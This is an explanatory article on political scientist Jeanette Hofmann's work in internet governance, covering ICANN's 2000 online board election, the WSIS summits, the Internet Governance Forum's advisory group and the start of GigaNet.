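# Jeanette Hofmann's participation in WSIS, ICANN and the Internet Governance Forum

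## Who is Jeanette Hofmann, and which internet governance bodies did she work in?

Jeanette Hofmann is a German political scientist who studies internet governance, the making of shared rules, standards and decisions that shape how the internet runs and is used. From 2000 onwards, she also worked in several internet governance bodies. She stood for election to the board of ICANN, the corporation that sets policy for internet domain names, and sat on the committee that picks some of its directors. She also coordinated civil society groups at the United Nations' World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) and advised the Internet Governance Forum, the annual UN forum that the summit created. She therefore writes about these institutions with inside knowledge and, at times, a stake in how they turned out.

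### From research to participation

Hofmann received her doctorate in Berlin in 1992 with a thesis on German technology policy. According to Freie Universität Berlin's *Prof. Dr. Jeanette Hofmann*, she was in the project group "Kulturraum Internet" (roughly, the internet as a cultural space) at the WZB Berlin Social Science Center from 1995 to 1999. There she studied how engineers set the internet's technical standards. Few German households were online at the time. In Freie Universität Berlin's *Who Rules the Internet?* (2017), she recalled that the network struck her as very open and almost free of rules compared with the telephone system, which the state had set up.

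Much of the standard setting takes place in the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which has no formal membership and lets anyone join its discussions. Its standards are voluntary, but a manufacturer who ignores them risks building equipment that cannot exchange data with the rest of the network.

In 2000 Hofmann began to lead a research programme on internet governance at the WZB and took on her first role at ICANN. From then on she both studied internet governance and took part in it. She worked at the London School of Economics from 2007 to 2010, then served until 2013 as an expert member of the German parliament's enquiry commission on the internet and digital society. In 2012 she became a founding director of the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin.

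Hofmann now holds four academic posts in Berlin, according to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Prof. Dr. Jeanette Hofmann*. She heads the group "Politics of Digitalization" at the WZB and has been professor of internet policy at the Freie Universität since January 2017. She also remains a director of the Humboldt Institute (HIIG), which gives her title as research director, and leads a group on technology, power and domination at the Weizenbaum Institute, which researches digital society. Her recent work covers disinformation and the regulation of platforms and AI, according to her speaker profile for the media conference Medientage München, *Prof. Dr. Jeanette Hofmann*.

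### ICANN and the root of the domain name system

The internet consists of many independent networks, and most of its rules come from agreement among their operators. The domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use, is an exception because it has a single root. The root determines which top-level domains, such as .org or .de, exist. If a top-level domain is missing from the root, names ending in it do not work for ordinary users anywhere. Whoever decides on changes to the root therefore has a kind of central control that is rare on the internet.

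That power began with the United States, whose government financed the research network from which the internet grew. Jonathan Postel headed the office that managed names and numbers under a government contract. According to TechTarget's *ICANN (Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers)*, the government then recommended a global, independent organisation for the job, and Postel chose the first members of its board. ICANN was founded in 1998 as a California nonprofit.

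Under the *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2022), ICANN coordinates the assignment of names in the root zone, the master list of top-level domains, and the policies for registering names beneath generic domains such as .org. Its board has sixteen voting directors and four non-voting liaisons, nearly all nominated by ICANN's own sections and committees, including its Nominating Committee. Originally, an At-Large membership of individual internet users was to choose nearly half of the board. Hofmann ran for the board under that plan in 2000 and later sat on the Nominating Committee.

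Of the bodies in which Hofmann worked, ICANN comes closest to having the power to regulate. It cannot pass laws, but it can set binding rules by contract. It signs agreements with registries, the organisations that each run a top-level domain, and accredits registrars, the companies that sell domain names to the public. Firms must accept ICANN's terms to enter the business, and those terms also affect their customers. ICANN has a smaller role in numerical addresses, coordinating policy with the five regional registries that distribute them.

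### The argument over who should be in charge

Other governments were always likely to object to ICANN, a private corporation under Californian law with only the US government behind it. In 2005 the US government still had to authorise every change to the root zone file, a role it gave up in 2016, and no other government took part. Governments objected partly on practical grounds, since the root affects every country, and partly on principle.

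There were three main positions on who should make the rules. Supporters of private management wanted ICANN and similar bodies to continue making them, with limited government involvement. Others held that states should make public policy, each with an equal voice, and looked to the UN. The multistakeholder approach was a middle position in which governments, companies, civil society and often technical experts all take part in making policy. Civil society here means people who organise outside both government and business, such as campaign groups, charities and, often, academics like Hofmann. The term "multistakeholder" describes who takes part but doesn't specify who decides when the participants disagree, and much of the later argument is about that question.

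The argument reached the UN at the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which met in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005. Governments negotiated and adopted its final texts, while companies and civil society groups attended and lobbied. The texts are political commitments that influence later UN negotiations, but no court can enforce them.

In Geneva the governments could not agree on whether the existing institutions were suitable, so they asked the UN Secretary-General to set up a Working Group on Internet Governance (WGIG) to prepare for the Tunis summit. Its 40 members came from governments, business and civil society, and took part as equals and in a personal capacity. They met four times in Geneva between November 2004 and June 2005. Their task was to define internet governance, identify the policy issues it covers and describe who should do what. They could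 only advise the summit.

The Working Group on Internet Governance (2005) defined internet governance as the work of governments, the private sector and civil society, "in their respective roles", to develop and apply shared principles, rules and procedures that shape how the internet evolves and how people use it. The members stressed that this covers far more than ICANN's names and addresses, and their list of issues included spam, cybercrime, the cost of international connections, free expression and privacy. They also complained that taking part in international bodies is often expensive, especially for developing countries, civil society organisations and small firms.

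The working group's members could not agree on control of the root. They set out four models for oversight but recommended none of them, according to *Working Group on Internet Governance Report* (2005) from ARIN, the regional address registry for North America. The US government had already announced that it did not intend to give up the root zone file, according to *Working Group on Internet Governance Releases Report*, a post on CircleID, a site for commentary on internet infrastructure. The members did agree on a new space for dialogue, open to all stakeholders "on an equal footing".

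The Tunis Agenda, which the World Summit on the Information Society adopted that November, repeated the working group's definition almost word for word. It then defined the "respective roles" in a way that favours governments. Policy authority over public issues is "the sovereign right of States", the private sector has an important role in technical and economic matters, and civil society has an important role "especially at community level". The working group's own list gave civil society a much broader role, which included engaging in policy processes and helping to hold political and market forces to account. The Tunis text also uses the words "equal footing", but to describe governments in relation to one another.

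The same text also supports defenders of private management. It states that the existing arrangements have worked effectively, with the private sector leading daily operations, and it keeps governments out of technical matters that do not affect public policy. It calls for a multistakeholder approach "as far as possible, at all levels", but describes the international management of the internet as "multilateral", the usual word for dealings among states. Each camp could therefore quote a passage in its favour. CircleID's *Notes from Tunis*, an eyewitness account, reported that the United States and ICANN kept control of the most important parts of the DNS for the time being.

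### The Internet Governance Forum and its advisory group

The concrete result of Tunis was the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a place for discussion that the Tunis Agenda asked the Secretary-General to convene. The IGF first met in Greece in 2006 and has been held annually since, with a different host country each time. Its mandate, reproduced in IP Justice's *The Mandate of the IGF*, is to discuss public policy on the internet, bring together bodies that deal with different parts of it, and take up questions that fall to no existing body. Governments, companies, civil society groups and technical experts attend.

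Paragraph 77 of the Tunis Agenda, in the text that CircleID published, gives the forum no oversight function and no part in the technical running of the internet, and describes it as a "neutral, non-duplicative and non-binding process". These limits may have been a condition of creating the forum, since a forum with the power to make decisions would have reopened the dispute over the root.

Hofmann belonged to the Multistakeholder Advisory Group (MAG), which chooses what the Internet Governance Forum discusses, from 2006 to 2010. Under the forum's *MAG Terms of Reference*, the group advises the UN Secretary-General on the programme and schedule. In practice, its members identify the themes, organise the main sessions and select the workshops, deciding by rough consensus. They serve unpaid and in a personal capacity, though the UN expects them to have links to the groups they come from.

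The Secretary-General appoints members for one year and normally renews them twice. Hofmann served longer, which suggests that the early group had looser terms. Under the same rules, the group has about 50 members, about 40 per cent of them from governments, though the actual numbers vary. The Internet Governance Forum's *The Multistakeholder Advisory Group, 2026* (2026) lists 40 members, with 13 from governments and nine each from civil society, business and the technical community. A separate Leadership Panel of ten, which did not exist in Hofmann's time, gives strategic advice and helps to raise money, according to a guide for civil society by ECNL (2025), a European centre for nonprofit law.

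For two decades the forum depended on periodic renewal. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly made it permanent in its *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly*, which also repeats the 2005 definition and commits governments to keeping internet governance "global and multi-stakeholder in nature". Governments adopted the document by consensus, but several delegations entered reservations, and disagreements over governance models and national sovereignty remained, according to Digital Watch's *Afternoon session*. The next meeting, the 21st, takes place in Nairobi from 14 to 18 December 2026.

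### Her roles from 2000 to 2014

The dates below come mainly from the CV in HIIG's *Prof. Dr. Jeanette Hofmann*, whose latest entries are from 2015. The CV does not list her 2000 candidacy or her work at the IETF. Information about her IETF work comes from *Hofmann, Jeanette*, a short biography on the Internet Governance Forum's website.

| Dates | Role | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Candidate in ICANN's online election | Stood for a board seat that individual internet users would fill |
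| 2000–2002 | Member, NGO and Academic ICANN Study (NAIS) | Worked with researchers and nonprofit groups who studied ICANN |
| 2003 | Member, editorial group of the IETF's "problem statement" working group | Helped to write up problems in how the IETF itself worked |
| 2003–2005 | Member, German civil society coordination group for WSIS | Worked with other German groups on the summit |
| 2003–2005 | Member, German government delegation to WSIS | Represented civil society within the delegation |
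| 2003–2005 (CV) or 2004–2006 (IGF biography) | Co-coordinator, Internet Governance Caucus | Helped to coordinate civil society positions on internet governance at WSIS |
| 2004 and 2005 | Voting member, ICANN Nominating Committee | Took part in selecting some board members and other office holders |
| 2005–2010 | Partner, Internet Governance Project, Syracuse University | Belonged to a university research project on the subject |
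| 2006 | Founding member, GigaNet | Helped to start the Global Internet Governance Academic Network |
| 2006–2010 | Member, MAG | Advised on the programme of the IGF |
| 2014 | Co-chair, NETmundial | Co-chaired a global multistakeholder meeting on the future of internet governance |
| From 2014 | Member, ICANN's Accountability & Governance Public Experts Group | Joined a group of outside experts on ICANN's accountability |

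The table omits WGIG because neither biography lists her as a member. The only real conflict between the biographies is over the dates of her caucus role. The CV puts all three of her WSIS roles under a single entry, 2003 to 2005, which is also the span of the summit. The IGF biography dates the caucus role separately, from 2004 to 2006. Those dates seem more exact and would mean that she continued for a while after Tunis, but neither text explains the difference. Under both versions she held the post in 2004 and 2005, while WGIG was at work and when governments met in Tunis.

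The last entry, her membership of the ICANN group, has a firm starting point because HIIG (2014) announced it on 27 August 2014, but it has no recorded end.

Her later appointments are mostly German. She joined acatech, the German academy of engineering sciences, in October 2025, and in January 2026 she took up a supervisory seat at the public broadcaster Deutschlandfunk, which she holds until the end of 2031. She is still involved in internet governance. The Weizenbaum Institute lists her as a member of the German steering committee for the IGF and as co-chair of the executive committee of NETmundial+10, the April 2024 successor to NETmundial. Participants at that meeting endorsed guidelines for running multistakeholder processes, and the General Assembly took note of them in the resolution that made the IGF permanent.

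## What did she do at ICANN, and what did its 2000 election teach her?

Hofmann first took part in ICANN as a candidate for its board. In October 2000, internet users around the world elected five board members in an online vote, the first global election of its kind. She stood in Europe and lost. Over the next few years she studied the election, served on the committee that took over much of the election's purpose, and developed an argument about why civil society can lose by taking part in such institutions.

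### How the election worked

ICANN's original board had 19 seats. Nine were for the At-Large membership of individual users and nine for the "supporting organisations", which brought together technical and commercial groups. ICANN's founders did not settle how users would fill their seats. In November 1999 the board favoured having users elect a council, which would choose the directors. Nonprofit groups protested at the board's next meeting, in Cairo in March 2000, and the board agreed to let users elect directors themselves, but only for five of the nine seats, one from each of five world regions. Members of the founding board kept the other four.

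This history comes from the Carter Center's *Report on the Global, On-Line, Direct Elections for Five Seats*. The Center, founded by former US president Jimmy Carter, normally observes national elections. Chuck Costello, who wrote the report, had also sat on the seven-member committee that designed ICANN's election, so he was partly assessing his own work.

Anyone with an email address and a postal address could join for free. Applicants registered on ICANN's website between 25 February and 31 July 2000, waited for a letter containing a PIN, then returned to the site to activate their membership. Voting ran from 1 to 10 October. Voters ranked the candidates, and if nobody had more than half of the first preferences, the last-placed candidate dropped out and those ballots moved to the voters' next choices. Only North America needed this procedure, because the winners in the other four regions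 had a majority on the first count.

ICANN had expected at most 20,000 members. About 158,000 people completed the first step, roughly 76,000 activated their membership and 34,035 voted. The Carter Center gave these figures by region:

| Region | Activated members | Votes cast | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific | 38,397 | 17,745 | 46% |
| Europe | 23,519 | 11,309 | 48% |
| North America | 10,694 | 3,449 | 32% |
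| Latin America | 3,571 | 1,402 | 39% |
| Africa | 321 | 130 | 41% |

Each region elected one director, so a vote in Africa carried more than 130 times the weight of one in Asia-Pacific. The designers knew regional seats would have this kind of effect and expected a later, worldwide ballot for the remaining four seats to offset it, but ICANN never held one.

### Her candidacy

The European ballot had seven places. A nominating committee appointed by the board filled five, and members could fill the other two by endorsing candidates between 15 August and 8 September. More than 70 people sought endorsements. According to ICANN's *Europe Region Candidates for Member-Nomination*, Andy Müller-Maguhn, spokesman for the German hacker association Chaos Computer Club, received 2,886 endorsements and Hofmann 1,270, which put both on the ballot.

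Lutz Donnerhacke came third with 912 endorsements, almost twice the required minimum, but did not get a place. In *Endorsement results*, on ICANN's question-and-answer forum, Otstavnov (2000) asked where Donnerhacke had gone. Hofmann replied that the committee had already taken five of the seven places.

Hofmann's candidate statement, *European Region Nominee*, presented her as a researcher with no financial interest in ICANN's business. She had studied how the IETF reached consensus on IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing protocol. She wrote that ICANN would be legitimate internationally only if it became a democratic body representing all the users its decisions affected, directly or indirectly. She considered names and numbers a public resource, so she thought ICANN's work concerned the public however narrow its tasks were. The IETF had shown that decisions could remain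 open to anyone who wanted to take part.

She made few promises about policy. Her main concern was the At-Large membership, whose future ICANN had not yet settled. She wanted the members to write their own proposal for its future and offered to help them organise.

During the campaign, a user asked whether an election with so few members could be representative (Leisegang 2000, *Representativity of the voting*). Hofmann answered that it was not representative and was not meant to be. She thought some board members disliked the idea of an election and had settled for a small one among a few thousand experts. The German press and some Asian governments had upset that plan by drawing in far more people. She expected commercial and political interests to sign up as many voters as they could in future, and hoped national rivalries would not follow.

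Müller-Maguhn won the European seat with almost 6,000 votes, more than half of those cast, and remained on the board until June 2003. In his introduction to a widely circulated interview, the Dutch media theorist Geert Lovink mistakenly wrote that Hofmann became briefly famous when she "got elected as an ICANN at Large member" (Lovink (2004), in *Open Ends*). She ran for director and lost, and At-Large members were not elected, since people joined by signing up.

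### What the researchers found

In early 2001 Hofmann joined the NGO and Academic ICANN Study (NAIS), a group of researchers and campaigners from several continents who examined the election independently of ICANN's own review. They published their conclusions that August in *ICANN, Legitimacy, and the Public Voice* (2001).

The group was independent of ICANN but not neutral about the election. It said its work was based on a belief in public representation. Going by the candidate list in Internet News' *ICANN Taps Nominees*, at least two members besides Hofmann had also been candidates in 2000: Alan Levin in Africa and Raúl Echeberría in Latin America. The Markle Foundation, an American charity that paid for most of the study, had also funded part of the election and the Carter Center's monitoring of it.

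Hofmann wrote the chapter on Europe with Christian Ahlert and Stefaan Verhulst. They interviewed candidates, officials, journalists and activists by email, and used a University of Hamburg study of 310 newspaper articles. Members came from 44 European countries, but 28 had fewer than 100 members, including Slovakia with 14. German speakers were clearly over-represented. Internet access alone could not explain this, because Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands had high access but few members. Hofmann and her co-authors attributed much of the difference to active user groups and press coverage in Germany, including a campaign by the news site Spiegel Online.

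Nearly all the people they contacted objected to the nominating committee's five choices, which many saw as favouring industry. The authors suspected that this had helped the two candidates endorsed by members by making them look more democratic in comparison. Even so, most of the Europeans they consulted seemed satisfied with the election overall and thought its technical failures could be fixed.

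The full group recommended keeping the election and building a proper organisation around it:

- Membership would stay open to anyone who registered online and confirmed by post.
- Members would get a secretariat, an elected council and working groups, so that they could debate policy between elections.
- They would directly elect as many directors as the supporting organisations chose, which at the time meant nine. Five would represent regions, and the rest would come from a worldwide ballot in which no region could win more than a quarter of the seats.
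- ICANN would accept binding limits on its powers and a stronger independent panel to review its decisions.

Equal numbers mattered because changing the bylaws required a two-thirds majority of the board. With nine seats, the users' directors could block changes that harmed users, and the group warned that fewer than a third of the seats would seriously damage ICANN's legitimacy. The group put the cost of the 2000 election at about $350,000. Even if running the membership cost $1 million, that would be less than four cents per registered .com name.

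ICANN's own review, the At-Large Study Committee's *Final Report on ICANN At-Large Membership* (2001), proposed limiting the voting membership to individual domain name holders. NAIS had rejected this restriction because many users with an interest in ICANN owned no domain name and companies held most of the names. Both plans still provided for directors elected by users.

Hofmann returned to the election in *Verfahren der Willensbildung und Selbstverwaltung im Internet* (2002), a 149-page study in German that she wrote with Jessica Schattschneider for the WZB. According to its abstract, the first part analyses ICANN's structure through its bylaws. The second follows the election from the earliest membership committees to the vote, with particular attention to how ICANN made its decisions. Hofmann and Schattschneider described it as the first German-language study of the election and treated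 the vote as an experiment in democracy beyond the nation state.

### The 2002 reform and the Nominating Committee

ICANN adopted neither plan. Its 2002 reform abolished the elected seats and gave users a single liaison, who could attend board meetings but not vote. By about 2007, according to GISWatch's *Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN)*, a new Nominating Committee chose eight of the fifteen voting directors and the supporting organisations chose six.

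Users have since regained one of the sixteen votes on ICANN's board. Under the current bylaws, the At-Large community, now a network of user groups with regional organisations, selects the director who holds that vote, without a general ballot of individual users.

The Nominating Committee became one of the few routes by which civil society could still influence who sat on the board. An advisory committee for users picked five of the Nominating Committee's members, who together with a representative of non-commercial users held about a third of its votes. Hofmann was a voting member in 2004 and 2005, and helped fill seats through the system that had replaced the elections she defended. Her biographies give only the post and the dates, so her influence on particular appointments is unknown. According to GISWatch, the committee brought more outsiders and slightly more women into ICANN's leadership.

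### Why she thought participation had backfired

By 2004 Hofmann had turned the episode into a general argument, first in a German paper whose title translates as "The Short Dream of Democracy on the Net" and then in her interview with Lovink. It runs as follows:

1. International organisations lack democratic legitimacy, because the people whom their decisions affect cannot vote the diplomats out of office.
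2. Cooperation with civil society groups helps them with this problem. The groups bring expertise, and their presence makes the organisation look more open and fair.
3. The groups join because they hope to change policy, but in most fields they have not changed it much. ICANN's five elected directors had hardly any effect on its domain name policy.
4. Once the groups hold formal roles, others ask whom they represent. The groups then take the blame for the democratic deficit that they had come to reduce.

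ICANN was her main example. After the election, she argued, its inner circle attacked the users' directors as unrepresentative, and most people came to remember the vote as a failure. She accepted that the vote was unrepresentative, as any global election would be. But not every government took part in ICANN's governmental committee, and only a small minority of companies and engineers participated at all. ICANN held only the users to the standard of being representative, and the other groups then agreed to remove them, "the weakest stakeholder in the game".

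The Carter Center's account of the regional seats supports her charge of a double standard. ICANN's bylaws required regional balance across the whole board, but the supporting organisations chose nine directors without providing for it, so the users' seats alone had to meet the requirement. Users' votes in the election carried very unequal weight partly because nobody had made the other groups comply.

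Her claim that nobody had expected a representative election is too strong. She had said the same in September 2000, so she did not invent it after her defeat. But Winfried Schüller, a rival candidate in Europe, answered the same question on the same forum by calling the election representative, because he thought everyone who really cared about domain names would take part. In her own candidate statement, she had also asked for a body that "represents all users", which gave people reason to judge the result by that standard.

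Critics also had better objections to the election than that it was unrepresentative. In the last days of registration, a surge of applicants overwhelmed ICANN's server, and an unknown number of people gave up. A fault then kept people from voting for half of the first day. More seriously, the Carter Center found it almost impossible to check the integrity of the voters' list. People could register more than once with different email addresses, and there were signs that voters in Asia had been registered in batches. A Japanese company and some government agencies had apparently solicited votes for a Japanese candidate.

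Hofmann leaves these problems out of her argument in the interview. They are a reason to doubt that the 2000 system could have worked for an election with higher stakes, though not obviously a reason to abolish the users' seats. Costello called the registration process seriously flawed but valid as a basis for a first, experimental election, and recommended improvements for the next one. NAIS took a similar view.

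### Did users have any influence?

Research by the American legal scholar John Palfrey gives some support to Hofmann's third step, that participation changes little. In *The End of the Experiment* (2004), Palfrey reviewed the election and more than 100,000 public comments on ICANN's work. He concluded that ICANN's attempt at representative and open decision making had largely failed. ICANN had retreated from elections, and its other ways of involving users had proved ineffective.

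A companion study, summarised in CircleID's *A Study on Public Participation in ICANN*, found that of 723 resolutions the board passed, 597 had no dissenting votes. That fits Hofmann's impression that the elected directors made little difference, but can't confirm it. Directors may settle their disagreements before a vote, and five people on a board of 19 could not have carried a resolution alone.

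*The Virtues of Deliberative Policymaking*, a sharp reply to the companion study, objected that online comment forums were a "small and misleading corner" of ICANN. It argued that ICANN makes policy by deliberation, meaning discussion among those involved, and that nobody should expect a small technical coordinator to run a global democracy. Its point about the forums is fair, since people could influence ICANN in other ways.

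On the second point, Hofmann took deliberation seriously as a substitute for majority rule where no global majority could exist. But she told Lovink that ICANN's experience showed it could work only with protection for minorities and other safeguards like those in national constitutions. The 2002 reform is good evidence for her view, because users could still join the discussion afterwards but had lost the votes they might have used to defend their place in it.

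When she ran in 2000, Hofmann hoped that open participation would make ICANN legitimate. Four years later she put more weight on limiting power and preventing its abuse, and called for a "Montesquieu for information society", after the French philosopher of the separation of powers.

### The contrast with the IETF

Both ICANN and the IETF reformed themselves in the early 2000s, and Hofmann compared them to argue that ICANN had a choice in how it did so. ICANN's president wrote a proposal, a board member took charge of carrying it out, and the supporting organisations could comment without knowing how much their comments counted. The IETF's chair instead set up the "problem statement" group, which anyone could join and which Hofmann served as an editor.

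Her explanation was that the IETF depends on its participants, because it cannot write useful standards unless the industry helps to develop them. She said ICANN saw its task as technical coordination, which it did not think required democratic procedures, and at times treated input from below as noise that made it less efficient. She replied that even technical standards bodies take care to use legitimate procedures. In her view, the reform failed to build trust, and people have little reason to volunteer their time to an organisation they do not trust.

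The comparison is somewhat harsh on ICANN. Unlike the IETF's rules, ICANN's bind a whole industry, and with more money at stake, organised interests can capture an open process more easily. But the rules' reach also strengthens her case for including users, because the people they bind cannot simply choose others.

### Who should control the root?

Hofmann was more pragmatic than many critics about the US government's control of the DNS root. She told Lovink that control by one country was unacceptable in principle, and that in the long run several bodies should share authority over the root, addresses and names, each with members from government, industry and civil society. But she found the existing arrangement stable and more or less acceptable in practice. She thought Washington would never dare to disable a major country domain such as .fr or .jp, partly because so many people were watching.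 Any replacement would therefore have to be as cautious as the Americans had been, as well as more legitimate. She mentioned one idea from civil society, an international convention giving every country a right to its own entry in the root.

In a comment below the interview, a reader named Brett Watson objected that the problem was already practical. He cited Site Finder, which VeriSign, the company that runs .com, used to send people who mistyped an address to its own search page. He argued that most of those affected had opposed the service but had no say. His example doesn't contradict Hofmann's prediction, because it concerned a company's conduct under .com and not the removal of a country from the root, but it does show that she had worried about the least likely abuse.

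Hofmann returned to ICANN ten years later over the question of what should replace American oversight. As the US government prepared to give up its role, ICANN began reviewing its own accountability. ICANN's *Accountability & Governance Public Experts Group Members Announced* (2014) lists Hofmann as one of four outside experts in the group, along with Larry Strickling, the US official responsible for the government's side of the transition.

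The group's only job was to choose up to seven advisors for the review, according to *FYI… A Call for Candidates*, a notice sent to a mailing list. In October 2014 the four agreed on the expertise they wanted, according to ICANN's *Summary of Public Experts Group Meeting October 14, 2014* (2014), and in December they announced their selection. That ended their formal task, although ICANN noted that they could be called on again. The published notices report the group's joint decisions and do not identify Hofmann's own views.

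## What did she do at WSIS, the Internet Governance Forum and GigaNet?

While Hofmann was working out why civil society had lost at ICANN, she was also taking part in WSIS, which she was more hopeful about. She co-coordinated the Internet Governance Caucus there and was a civil society member of the German government's delegation.

### Two positions at one summit

As a coordinator of the caucus, Hofmann could speak publicly for civil society and criticise governments. But governments disagreed about whether NGOs should count as observers, which meetings they could attend and where they could speak. Delegates attend as part of a government, so her place in the German delegation would have spared her much of this argument. It also put her close to the officials who decided what Germany would accept.

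The two roles could easily conflict. Members of a delegation can't comfortably attack its national position in public, but a caucus sometimes needs its coordinators to do so, and other activists may question a delegate's loyalty. The two sides could also disagree on policy. Hofmann told Lovink that most members of the OECD, a group of mainly wealthy states that includes Germany, wanted little or no government involvement in running the internet. Civil society groups wanted public policy to do more, at least on access and rights. However, she did not tell Lovink about any conflict of loyalty. She considered it a step forward that governments accepted civil society delegates, as Canada, Switzerland, Denmark and Finland had also done.

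Her clearest recorded intervention for civil society is a short statement on WGIG's report, from the months before the Tunis summit. In it, Hofmann named three subjects that needed more attention:

- **Human rights.** The working group had said that security measures and criminal investigations must respect human rights. She wanted rights to serve as a standard for every area of internet governance.
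- **Privacy.** She called the group's recommendations a great step forward, but worried that governments would forget them while they fought over the internet's core technical resources.
- **Universal access.** She thought a global framework would be largely meaningless if more than half of the world's people could not get online. She asked for coordinated global governance that treated access to infrastructure as a public good.

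Governments granted part of this in the Tunis Agenda. They reaffirmed the freedom to seek and share information, and agreed that measures on security, cybercrime and spam must respect privacy and free expression. Olga Cavalli's chapter in Drake's *Internet Governance* (2010), a UN book about the 2009 forum, quotes the paragraph. Privacy therefore stayed in the text despite the dispute over the root, but the paragraph ties it to security measures, as the working group had already done, and is narrower than the general standard Hofmann had asked for.

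### What she thought WSIS had achieved

Hofmann gave Lovink her assessment, which partly concerned procedure, in 2004, after the Geneva summit and before WGIG began work. Each UN summit sets its own rules, but she observed that they tend to build on those of earlier summits. At WSIS, NGOs had meeting rooms on the conference premises for the first time, and speaking slots for civil society and business at plenary meetings were becoming routine. Civil society groups had also set up an international bureau to deal with governments. She thought later summits were unlikely to reverse these gains.

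She also considered it "safe to say" that persistent pressure from civil society had played a significant part in shifting the summit's focus from technology towards people and human rights. The UN had put the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), its telecommunications agency, in charge of the summit, and the early discussions were mostly about technology. The final Geneva declaration opens with a commitment to a "people-centred, inclusive and development-oriented Information Society" and calls the Universal Declaration of Human Rights an essential foundation.

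The paragraph on human rights was among the most contested in the declaration. This surprised Hofmann, more as a political lesson than as a legal dispute, because she had come to see freedom of opinion and expression as a condition for any real information society. She concluded that nobody could take respect for human rights for granted anywhere.

*Digital Solidarities, Communication Policy and Multi-stakeholder Global Governance* (Raboy, Landry and Shtern, 2010), a study of the summit, describes the difficult history of UN debates about information. A 1948 conference on freedom of information split so badly that most of its proposals came to nothing. The United States, Britain and Singapore later left UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, after a bitter dispute over a report on world communication. Given this history, agreement on a text that affirmed free expression was an achievement, regardless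 of who deserved the credit.

Raboy and colleagues agree with Hofmann about procedure. They call the first phase a watershed and write that it gave civil society "precedent-setting participatory access" to UN policymaking. They sympathize with the summit's activists, whom they thank for inspiring the book, but they did not depend on Hofmann's account. But saying that civil society had access is a weaker claim than saying it influenced the text. Hofmann's description of the fight over human rights implies that some governments were on the same side as the NGOs, so it is hard to know how much of the result to attribute to either group.

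Her claim of influence also seems to conflict with her argument about ICANN, in the same interview, that civil society groups seldom change policy. Both can be true because the stakes differed. A non-binding declaration has little effect on governments, while a change in ICANN's rules affects businesses directly. Civil society may therefore have had most influence where the outcome mattered least to its opponents.

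### Her doubts about keeping governments out

Hofmann's view of the state changed around the time of WSIS. She told Lovink that she used to believe in a strict hands-off approach. She thought governments would impose a national logic on the first communication network that crossed borders, and so change its character. Like many others, she suspected that their intervention would also slow innovation.

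By 2004 she found it less obvious that self-regulation could protect what people liked most about the internet, the freedom to communicate. Her example was spam, which threatened email, the most widely used service. She did not know whether national law, global rules or better technology would solve the problem. She wanted a systematic public discussion of who should do what, and also valued WGIG for this reason, although she expected few new ideas from it in so short a time.

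This modest change separated Hofmann from the defenders of purely private management, and it fits her insistence on human rights, which in practice depend heavily on states for protection. She did not argue that governments should take over. The spam example shows that private operators had not solved a serious problem by themselves, but it does not prove that governments would do better.

Six years later, in her chapter for Drake, she wrote that WSIS would probably come to be seen as a turning point. She thought the summit, despite endless controversies that had often seemed counterproductive, had established that ICANN was accountable to a much wider public than the US government and the internet industry. The IGF also came out of WSIS, where civil society had proposed it as a compromise when negotiations between governments reached deadlock.

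### Inside the forum's advisory group

UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan appointed Hofmann to the forum's first advisory group, later known as the MAG, on 17 May 2006. The group had 47 members and five months to prepare the first meeting, in Athens, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Establishes Advisory Group to Assist Him in Convening Internet Governance Forum* (2006). In 2008 the UN replaced a third of the members and raised the number of women from nine to 16 out of 50, according to the United Nations' *Multistakeholder Advisory Group Renewed to Prepare Internet Governance Forum Meeting in Hyderabad* (2008). Hofmann stayed on until 2010.

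Little is on record about what Hofmann argued in the group. The IGF's secretariat published some of the members' emails but removed the writers' names under the Chatham House rule. The best evidence is her chapter for Drake, which draws on her experience as a member but rarely separates her own position from the group's.

She recalled that a "pervasive sense of risk" dominated the first meetings. Members wondered how to keep an open dialogue constructive, whether to limit the number of workshops, and even whether they could treat workshops as separate from the forum. The hardest question was whether to discuss "critical internet resources", mainly the domain names, addresses and root that had divided governments at WSIS. The group could not agree to put them on the Athens programme because many members feared that participants would use the session to publicly attack ICANN.

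Hofmann did not name the members who objected, but ICANN was well represented. The UN's list includes three ICANN directors and one ICANN vice-president. When someone in Athens brought up political authority over the root anyway, the panel did not respond, and the moderator changed the subject.

The subject of critical resources returned slowly. The 2007 meeting in Rio de Janeiro had a main session on them, but much of it concerned what the term covered. Some participants pointed out that, for developing countries, electricity might qualify. Some members also wanted to keep "enhanced cooperation" off the agenda. The Tunis Agenda had promised this in deliberately vague terms. Some governments understood it as an equal say for all states in internet policy, and others as better cooperation within the existing institutions.

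At the 2008 meeting in Hyderabad, the advisory group gave both subjects main sessions. It also tried a session with no panel, in which the audience led the discussion, and used the format for other subjects in later years. Participants discussed why companies were so slow to adopt the newer IPv6 addresses, and argued openly about what enhanced cooperation meant. Hofmann thought people now treated opposing interpretations as legitimate. By early 2009, a draft programme in the group's emails, published by the Internet Governance Forum (2009), classed both subjects as "mature themes" and proposed three-hour round tables to look for common ground.

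Hofmann was judging sessions that she had helped to plan, and she acknowledged that an objective assessment was impossible. The change in the agenda is well documented, but its causes are less certain. She partly credited the forum's open format, but also noted that more engineers and other practitioners attended than at WSIS, and that people may have grown tired of the old argument.

### GigaNet and the need for an academic home

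WSIS had brought Hofmann together with other academics who studied internet governance and campaigned on it, but after the summit ended in Tunis they had no obvious place to continue the research. In December 2005 she became a partner in a small existing group, the Internet Governance Project, a US-based consortium that analysed internet policy. Mueller (2005), in *IGP welcomes Jeanette Hofmann as new partner*, announced that she was joining five other academics and praised her mix of scholarship and "real-world involvement".

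In early 2006 Hofmann, Milton Mueller and several others began to discuss a wider network. Mueller (2017) traces its origin to a meeting from 15 to 18 June in Kurort Rathen, a village on the Elbe near Dresden. The communication scholars Wolfgang Kleinwächter and Peng Hwa Ang, both former members of WGIG, organised the event, and UNESCO helped to pay for it. About 40 academics from 20 countries came. They discussed plans for GigaNet in one session and formed a start-up group of 15 members, including Hofmann.

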